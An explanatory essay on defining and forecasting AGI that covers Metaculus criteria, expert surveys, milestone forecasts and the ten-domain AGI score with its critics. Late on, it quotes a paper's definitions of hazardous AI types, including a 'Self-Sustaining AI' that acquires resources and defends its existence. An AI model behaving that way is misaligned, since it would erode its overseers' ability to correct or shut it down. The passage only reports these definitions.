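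For years, general models failed the Montezuma criterion because they couldn't play well enough. In early 2025, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* described a trial of Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer, on a simplified first level. The agent struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colors. The post nevertheless said that the Metaculus question had been answered in spirit since 2020, because GPT-3 and Agent57, a program that learned to play many Atari games, were general enough, and that the Montezuma criterion was keeping it open.

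In 2026, Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reported on a paper by the computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues, who wrote that a language model is almost certain to fail at a game it has not seen before. But Montezuma's Revenge dates from 1984, and a model may well have been trained on guides to it. The criterion requires the system to "learn" the game but, unlike the SAT criterion, doesn't limit what the training data may contain. A model might qualify by recalling a walkthrough, without showing the ability to learn that Togelius thinks is missing.

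General models improved a lot at familiar games that summer. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps spread over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Results were worse on Slay the Spire, a card game that changes with each run. Agents with software built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

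In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug had GPT-6 Astra play Montezuma's Revenge. Krug doubted that the run met the question's detailed criteria. To count, a run must cover all 24 rooms within the time limit using only the screen and the standard controls, and the same system must pass the other three tests.

Another Astra run that month shows how much the harness can matter. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an enthusiast, CozyBlaze, had the model play through Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. Software paused the game while Astra thought, then carried out the moves Astra had chosen. Astra received its character's position as well as screenshots. A strict judge could reject such a run under the Montezuma criterion because the model had more than visual input. CozyBlaze said people shouldn't treat the run as a benchmark.

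The pauses also make the 100-hour limit ambiguous, because "real-time play" could include them or not. The Portal recordings last about 24 hours, or about two hours with the pauses edited out. The phrase "the equivalent of" suggests that Aguirre wanted to limit how much practice a system gets rather than how fast it thinks. If so, only the two hours would count. For a model that needs months to finish a game, whether the pauses count could decide the result. *Hurtling through 2026* suggests comparing the computation that a person and a model use to reach the same level. This would avoid the problem but require a rough estimate of how much computing a brain does.

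### One system and a ruling

Mollick credits three different models in his list, but the question requires "a single unified software system". Aguirre meant a system integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. He wanted to exclude specialized programs joined together for the four tests.

The unified-system rule was a serious obstacle in 2020, when the programs that played Atari games could not write a sentence. One trader on the prediction site Manifold bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of both the game and this rule. The rule is less of an obstacle now that a single model can read images, write and operate a computer. But such a model still needs a harness to play a game, and the criteria don't specify how much help from other software is allowed.

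A developer's "confident credible statement" that its system can pass all four tests is enough to resolve the question, even if nobody has run them all. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, Aguirre and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. OpenAI could therefore prompt a resolution by saying that Astra meets the criteria. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, called Astra the start of AGI, but he was making a broader claim and didn't address the four tests.

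On October 26, 2026, the question was still open, and Metaculus showed a median of September 3, 2027. The lower quartile was September 23, 2026, so forecasters placed a quarter of the probability before a date that had already passed. This can make sense because the official answer is the date when somebody first publicly described the winning system, even if the ruling comes later. Some forecasters may have thought an existing system already qualified, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

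### The harder question

Metaculus' other question is about when the first "general AI system" will be devised, rather than the first "weakly general" one. Its tests only have to be ones that at least some humans can complete. Manifold's traders bet on a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which gives an older wording of the criteria in full.

The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favor the human participants. One success is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed, which avoids some of the uncertainty about the Loebner format. In October 2025, forecasters on a separate question expected an AI to pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test in May 2029. The median forecast for general AI was four years later, so forecasters apparently expected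 other criteria to take longer.

One of these criteria is physical. Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car or an equivalent. One demonstration is enough here too. The laundry-folding and robot-dog results show progress in controlling robots, but neither task involved following a manual to fit many small parts together. Even if a language model met every other criterion, the question could stay open for years because no system had assembled the model car.

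The coding test requires at least 90% on interview-level problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Only the system's first answer to each problem counts, and it must pass all the checks for that problem. High scores on the best of several attempts, like those reported for MirrorCode, would not be enough.

The last test covers knowledge. In the older wording, the system needed at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and a mean of at least 90% across all subjects. Because of the minimum, one weak subject was enough to fail a system. For example, a system that scored 60% in one of the exam's 57 subjects and 91% in each of the others would fail, even though its mean would be 90.5%. Errors in the exam could also make a system fail. If the answer key were wrong for more than a quarter of the questions in one subject, a system that answered every question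 correctly would score below 75% in that subject.

By February 26, 2026, the Metaculus question no longer had this minimum. The version stored that day in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires only the 90% mean, as does the March 15 version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The change makes the knowledge test easier for a jagged system, but the question as a whole still follows a weakest-link rule because the system has to pass all four tests.

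A separate question on the exam, Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), was still open in November 2025, with a median forecast of January 2026. Forecasters expected success on the exam more than seven years before the first general AI system. Part of such a gap comes from requiring a system to pass several tests. If four tests were independent and equally hard, a system would need about an 84% chance of passing each one to have an even chance of passing all four.

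### Why the date moved later

The Decoder reported in 2023 that the median forecast for weakly general AI had reached January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. The median date then moved later from mid-2025 to mid-2026, while AI systems kept improving.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2025 | May 2, 2027 | – |
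| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 | – |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 26, 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

The Metaculus forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, then almost a year earlier over the next three months.

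The passage of time could explain the whole delay. In August 2025, forecasters put the chance that the answer would be a date before January 9, 2026 at 25%, before April 19, 2027 at 50%, and before June 5, 2030 at 75%. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it lay before July 26, 2026, when the question was still open. A forecaster who had learned nothing else would discard that 36% and find the midpoint of the remaining 64%, which is the 68% point of the original forecast. This point falls in July 2029, or around the start of 2029 if the probability declines over time instead of being spread evenly.

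The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, earlier than either result. Waiting alone would have moved the date further than it moved, so forecasters may well have become more optimistic in other respects. The calculation somewhat overstates the effect of waiting, because a later ruling could still select a system that already existed, and forecasters had reason to keep some of the 36%.

A change of mood among experts fits only part of the forecast's record. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop and thought they would take another decade to work. Between the end of August and the end of October, the median date for weakly general AI moved six months further into the future. Two months after dismissing agents, Karpathy tried newer coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind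 as a programmer. If opinions like his drove the forecast, the date should then have moved earlier, but by July it had moved another ten months further into the future.

The harder question is also evidence against growing pessimism. Its median moved eight months earlier between October 2025 and July 2026, from June 2033 to October 2032. Forecasters who had lost confidence in AI progress should have moved this median later as well. The passage of time without a qualifying system pushes it later by much less, because in October 2025 even the lower quartile was in October 2028. Removing the exam's every-subject minimum may have moved the median slightly earlier, but the exam was probably not the hardest of the four tests.

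Another possible explanation is that, as models improved and the question stayed open, forecasters took the fine print more seriously and realized that the answer depended on somebody running an obsolete contest and an old Atari game under particular conditions. This is hard to separate from the effect of waiting, since both come from the absence of a resolution. Forecasts on the smaller questions suggest that the game was not the only obstacle. In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) gave a median of January 2026 for an AI that learns the game in under 30 minutes. The weakly general AI question allows 100 hours, yet its forecast date was more than a year later. But only 61 people had answered the 30-minute question, and they may have expected a specialized game-playing program.

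The sudden drop after July 2026 followed Astra's release and Krug's run. The run attempted the one criterion that many people considered unmet, which would be a good reason to expect the question to resolve soon. However, the median for general AI fell by almost two years over the same months, and that question doesn't involve Montezuma's Revenge. Astra's broader abilities, or AI progress in general, probably explain much of both drops.

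Metaculus users can also propose and vote on "key factors" behind a forecast, but these are little help in interpreting it. In October 2025 the leading entries on the weakly general AI question included a war over Taiwan and a joke about an AI attending art school in Vienna. It is also unclear how many of the roughly 1,800 forecasters have read the criteria closely. Those who answer from the title alone are forecasting something closer to their own idea of AGI.

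The ruling will affect other forecasts. On another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one. Their median in October 2026 was 28 months. If Aguirre's panel decided that a system announced in September 2026 had qualified, the count would start then. If the panel required a new demonstration and that came in September 2027, the measured interval would be a year shorter for the same arrival date of superintelligent AI.

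## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

In late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030. Surveys of AI researchers and a standing panel of experts give later dates, from 2042 to 2098. The dates differ partly because different people answered and partly because the definitions vary. AI researchers have given answers more than half a century apart to two versions of almost the same question.

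### Every task or every occupation

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It asks some of them when *high-level machine intelligence* will exist, defined as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about *full automation of labor*, when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions cover all tasks and include a condition on cost. For the occupation question, respondents judge whether automation is feasible, regardless of adoption. They also ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

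In the 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers' combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but only in 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation. The occupation date should be no later than the task date, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply could take over every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether researchers really expected to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for several generations.

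*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the gap as early as 2016, when researchers expected full automation of labor to take 122 years. The gap remained in the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The Hungarian financial site Portfolio gives that survey's dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation | Gap |
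|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts assigns questions to respondents at random, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Those asked about tasks should therefore hold much the same views as those asked about occupations, so the gap between their answers must come from the questions and how people understand them.

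The 2023 survey paper suggests several reasons why answers to the task and occupation questions differed. Before the occupation question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about these particular jobs may have changed their estimate for all occupations. Only the task question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may also have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks. Others may have estimated when companies would actually replace workers, despite being instructed not to.

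A disruption to science would have to be very likely or very long to add 69 years by itself. The list of jobs seems a more plausible cause. Someone who has just thought about surgery may answer the question about every occupation by estimating when machines will master the hardest one, which is what a weakest-link rule requires. A respondent who reads "every task" without examples may picture a typical task instead. Researchers could test this idea by showing the same list before the task question. AI Impacts still called the size of the gap unexplained in 2026.

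Forecasts for the two questions are much closer at low probabilities. The combined forecast from 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. A government that wanted to be ready by the time the chance reached 10% would have had to choose between dates ten years apart, whereas the dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart.

One way to handle the conflict between the answers is to merge them. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this for the 2023 survey and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073. The merged forecast depends less on either wording, but it doesn't predict when either condition will be met, so it is of little use to someone who plans to act when one of them is met.

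The 2024 dates are also old. Researchers gave their answers in December 2024, and AI Impacts published them 21 months later. The researchers answered seven months before Epoch launched the tier of FrontierMath that GPT-6 Astra has since saturated. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts uses to build its list.

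### The Forecasting Research Institute's definition

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also includes superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the institute puts the same questions to members of the public. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them all about AGI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that:

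- can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

The 90th-percentile professional does the job better than nine in ten people employed in it. The comparison uses performance in 2025, so the standard won't rise as workers learn to use better AI. Narayanan, by contrast, expects the standard for human-level work in general to keep rising in this way.

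The definition requires a system to beat these professionals at 90% or more of the tasks in every occupation. The system can therefore fall short on one task in ten within each occupation, but it must meet the threshold in all of them. A system that beat the professionals at only 89% of tasks in one occupation would not qualify, even if it beat them at every task in all the others.

A footnote in the same report describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher human standard but does not require the system to meet it in every occupation. The two criteria in the main text are more precise, and panelists presumably had those in mind when they answered.

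The panel decides whether AGI exists. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that it does, and for the year this will happen if it happens. A majority could agree before a system meets a strict reading of the definition, because panelists might overlook a small gap in an obscure occupation. It could also take years to agree after a system qualified, if panelists disagreed about the evidence.

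Forecasting a vote is also different from forecasting the event itself. A panelist who is sure that AGI will exist by 2040 may still doubt that most colleagues will recognize it by then. The institute corrected both its announcement of the panel (*Introducing LEAP*) and the underlying report after the blogger titotal and others pointed out that they presented forecasts of panel votes as probabilities of the events themselves. A comment on the announcement records the correction.

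The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People who quote 2050 without the condition make AGI sound closer than the panel expects. Without the condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two questions, and the median forecaster may differ between them.

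### Forecasts for single abilities

The same wave included a much narrower question about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours. That was above the public's forecast and within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

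Panelists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. The horizon would have to double about every seven months to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, but only every 29 to 39 months after that to reach eight hours in 2030. If horizons kept doubling every seven months after Mythos Preview, a model would reach eight hours in early 2027.

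Some experts may have expected METR's shortage of long tasks to delay a published result, even if a model had the ability. But the wording doesn't require human parity across many occupations, so an all-tasks definition can't be why these forecasts were low.

Models also exceeded the panel's forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of especially difficult competitive programming problems. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

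The panel's experts disagree widely about single achievements. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in all the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

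### Definition or caution

A distant forecast date for AGI could reflect a demanding definition or an expectation of slow progress. Comparing the same people's answers to easier and harder questions helps to isolate the effect of the definition. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and a 50% chance that it could automate 99% within 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% doubled the forecast time, and 99% still falls short of parity on every task.

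The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's future impact on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks electricity as a "technology of the century" and agriculture as a "technology of the millennium". On average, the experts gave a 70% chance that AI would rank with electricity or higher by 2040. Their median forecasts for AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039, once the condition is removed. They expect AI to transform society, probably well before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

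Other surveys put the same questions to different groups. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues compared Anthropic's staff with the American public. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The answers about work are harder to interpret, because much of Anthropic's work is programming, at which AI is unusually good. Differences in people's jobs can't explain the gap over Nobel-level discoveries in the same way. Staff see new models before the public does, but they also work for a company that profits from high expectations.

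Forecasts that use looser definitions of AGI often give earlier dates, although they usually come from different people. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, as the Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll's definition required only that a system perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The poll was small and took place after Astra's release, whereas the institute's panel answered before it.

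A stricter definition doesn't always produce a later date. AI Impacts' condition for high-level machine intelligence is stricter than the institute's in most respects. It requires machines to do every task more cheaply than workers, whereas the institute allows one failure in ten and lets machines cost up to five times as much as workers. Yet AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042, eight years before the panel's conditional median. The institute's higher human standard and its vote may explain some of the gap, but the panelists were probably also more cautious than the researchers, or took the word "every" more seriously.

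Correcting the panel's forecasts for single abilities would probably not bring its AGI date close to the present. If the eight-hour horizon arrived in 2027 instead of 2030, and everything after it also came three years earlier, the median date for AGI would still be 2047. Panelists expect most of the wait to come after models can reliably handle a day of software work, as AI extends that ability to every other office job.

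The definition creates this second wait by requiring human parity in every occupation. The length of the wait depends on how quickly AI skills carry over from software to work that is harder to check, and the experts may again be too cautious here. Benchmarks in coding and mathematics provide little evidence about how quickly this happens. The definition probably accounts for more of the delay than the experts' caution does. Asking the same panel for dates under several definitions of AGI would give a much better estimate, but no survey has done this.

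### Low-end and high-end tasks

Forecasts can also treat each field separately. For programming, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In mid-January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence made forecasts for five fields, with a low-end and a high-end task in each. It gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the low-end task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the high-end one. Its author checked progress on August 13.

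| Field | Low-end task (80%) | By August 13 | High-end task (20%) | By August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story from one paragraph of instructions | Not yet, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that resembles a festival entry | Not yet |
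| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game as good as the worst that sell | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

If the probabilities were right, AI should on average complete four of the low-end tasks and one of the high-end ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had clearly completed two low-end tasks and probably a third one, and had arguably completed the high-end task in mathematics. The author estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than the January predictions implied.

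Progress differed a lot between fields. Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the Olympiad, and over the summer AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. But nobody had publicly documented an agent organizing a birthday party, although the author thought every part of the task was within reach. A good enough harness and a large enough budget might already have made it possible. Organizing a wedding was much further off, because an agent would have to negotiate with many suppliers without serious errors of reliability or judgment.

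Even these narrow predictions were sometimes only partly met. When the author wrote on X that AI could now produce a publishable mathematics paper, several people replied that agents could do the research but couldn't explain it well enough to write the paper. The author had mainly meant the mathematics and considered the prediction "beaten in spirit", but left its official status ambiguous.

The author delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which didn't always agree. Fable rated it likely that an agent had organized a party somewhere without anyone reporting it, while Sol rated the prediction as still open, and the author leaned toward Sol's rating. The results probably overstate progress on ordinary work, because the author picked tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

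## Two proposals for scoring an uneven profile

Surveys and panels rely on people to recognize AGI, but two research groups have proposed ways to measure it. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025, scores a system from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in January 2026 to report both the general level of a system's abilities and how unevenly they are spread, which they measure with a single index of jaggedness. The AGI score can stay the same while a dangerous ability grows, and the jaggedness index can even fall, so neither number is a reliable trigger for action.

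### Ten domains, ten points each

Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of mental skills. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence to decide which skills count. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people a range of tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

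The psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones and builds ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
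| Reading and writing | Understanding and proofreading a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
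| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, 22 were in the three memory domains, 10 in vision and hearing, and 7 in speed. It scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with gains mostly in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, but none in speed, storing memories or retrieving them. Neither model earned any of the four points available for avoiding made-up facts.

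There seem to be no newer scores. The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the published table in November. Todd expects GPT-5.4, with the right harness, to do better, especially on memory, but gives no figure. So anyone who wanted to act on the AGI score in late 2026 would have had to grade the current models themselves.

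### How human tests became AI tests

The definition lists tasks with examples and pass marks, and people have to grade the results. Where a good benchmark exists, the paper usually sets a minimum score on it, but a grader can reject a pass that seems to come from memorized answers. To check for memorization, graders can reword the questions or use similar ones. They can also replace a benchmark when a better one appears.

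Many of the tests come from American education. In science, a model earns one point for each subject, among physics, chemistry and biology, in which it gets the top grade on the Advanced Placement exams that high-school students take for college credit, up to a maximum of two points. A score of 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, earns all three points for writing. One of the reading points requires solving Winograd sentences, and a score above 85% on Winogrande counts as strong evidence of proficiency. GPT-4's reported 87.5% would meet that threshold but fall short of the 90% that the Metaculus question on weakly general AI requires on the same kind of test.

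Other tests come from psychologists' clinics and laboratories. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person uses feedback of "right" or "wrong" to work out a sorting rule, which then changes without warning. A model must make fewer than 15 errors. For working memory, it must answer questions about a film of up to three hours and recognize when the film doesn't contain the answer. The long-term memory questions are about a grocery list or a draft of a novel from an earlier conversation.

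Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern, count for four points. The researchers keep two private sets of puzzles and present each as pictures and in words. In each format, a model gets no points below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two from the 90th, so a model can improve from the 50th percentile to the 89th without gaining a point.

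This scoring also means about nine in ten people in the comparison group would lose points on the puzzles. The paper acknowledges that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is much more than a college degree. So an AI system could match most well-educated adults without meeting the paper's definition of matching one.

### What the total conceals

The total is a capped mean, so a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth scores 90%. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system with this score and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. Such a system would not count as AGI, because the definition requires 100%, but a problem arises if someone treats a lower score as close enough.

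Adam Khoja, another co-author, has made forecasts for a score of 95%. A system with that score can't fall below half in any domain, but it can completely lack a narrower skill. For example, a system could constantly invent facts, lose all four points for doing so, and still score 96%.

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a system will reach an AGI score of 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that most of the remaining gaps need only ordinary research and engineering. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast. His 50% date is more than 20 years earlier than the median date for AGI from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's definition also covers specialized professional skills, which the AGI score leaves out, though Khoja may also be more optimistic than the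 panel.

The cap hides exceptional strengths as well as weaknesses. The mathematics tests go no further than school competitions, undergraduate probability and multivariable calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks in 2025, so the later leap in FrontierMath results could not raise the mathematics score. In science, a model that passed physics and chemistry would already have both available points, so its score would stay the same even if it went from knowing no biology to knowing as much as an expert virologist.

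The researchers chose to measure common mental abilities instead of expert knowledge, and they don't present the score as a measure of danger. The paper separately defines several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI:

- *Pandemic AI* can design and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
- *Cyberwarfare AI* can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids.
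- *Self-Sustaining AI* can operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- *Recursive AI* can do all of AI research and development without people, and so create much more advanced systems.

A text-only system that could attack power grids would lose at least the 20 points for vision and hearing, so it could be a Cyberwarfare AI with a score of 80% or less. With separate definitions, action on such a system would not depend on whether it can hear. But the paper defines each type of system in only a sentence, without the tests and pass marks it provides for AGI. Deciding whether a system can "design and execute" an attack would require a separate evaluation, like those developers use for their capability thresholds.

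### Objections to the ten-domain score

Fourati objects to the plain mean because human abilities depend on each other, so a severe weakness in one should limit the whole. His preferred measure averages the generalized mean over exponents from −1 to 1, and it scores GPT-4 at 7% and GPT-5 at 24%.

He supports the lower figures by comparing them with results on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This comparison is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and harder or easier puzzles would have produced different scores.

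Stricter averages are also very sensitive to small changes in the weakest domain. Fourati simulates a "GPT-6" that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% instead of zero on storing memories. The ordinary mean rises by three percentage points, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to roughly 55%. A trigger set at a geometric mean of 50% would have remained far from being met while most other abilities improved, and then been met because of a modest improvement in memory.

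*A Definition of AGI* accepts much of the criticism. It compares a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. That comparison supports a weakest-link rule, but the paper's total score is a mean, which it offers for convenience.

The weights can also be disputed. The researchers gave every domain the same weight because they don't know which abilities matter most in AI. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of intelligence but gives half the weight to skills that combine sensing and movement, and the other half to the average score on four kinds of reasoning. A system without a body would score 50% even if it were perfect at all four.

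Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the domains are divided. McGrew's earlier list treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability, which the AGI score splits into two domains. Merging them, and weighting the resulting nine domains equally, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines how well definitions of AGI can settle disputes. Basing the domains on an established theory helps, because people making a claim about AGI can't change the list to suit their claim. But they still choose how to adapt the human tests, what tools and memory a model may use, and how to combine the results. It is also unclear whether a system only has to succeed when prompted. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect different graders to produce different scores, and leave readers to judge whose are reasonable. That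 may be acceptable in research, but it would cause trouble in a contract that paid out at a particular score.

A related dispute concerns workarounds. *A Definition of AGI* calls it a "capability contortion" when an AI system uses a strength to cover a weakness. For example, a model that can't store memories may reread a very long record of its work each time, and a model that invents facts may search the web. The paper describes these workarounds as brittle and expensive, and predicts that rereading will fail on tasks that take days or weeks.

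For an action trigger, it hardly matters whether a system remembers its plan or reads it from a file, as long as it can carry the plan out. Workarounds have also lasted longer than the paper's argument implies. Mollick's teams of Fable agents kept a project going for more than a week using a written manual, although the manual eventually slowed them down.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), another team at Google DeepMind, say in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that existing efforts, including this one, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They propose ten faculties of their own, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They would give the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a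 high-school education. For each faculty, they would report the share of people that the system outperforms, with no overall score.

The paper describes a system above the median in all ten faculties as likely to perform well in many real settings. Few people would meet that standard. If the faculties were independent, about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. The real share is larger because human abilities are positively correlated, but it would still be well below half. Almost nobody would meet the paper's stricter profile, which requires the 99th percentile in every faculty.

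Burnell and colleagues propose testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, so many of the workarounds would count as ability. They admit that a model's measured intelligence would then depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Nobody can fill in the whole profile, because there are no good tests yet for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

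Commenters on AI Frontiers, which also published Khoja and Hiscott's essay, raised other objections. One thought the definition left out earlier work with better experimental methods. Another argued that the decisive change may come when many capable agents coordinate as fast as human institutions, and that a test of a single system would not detect this.

### A floor with spikes

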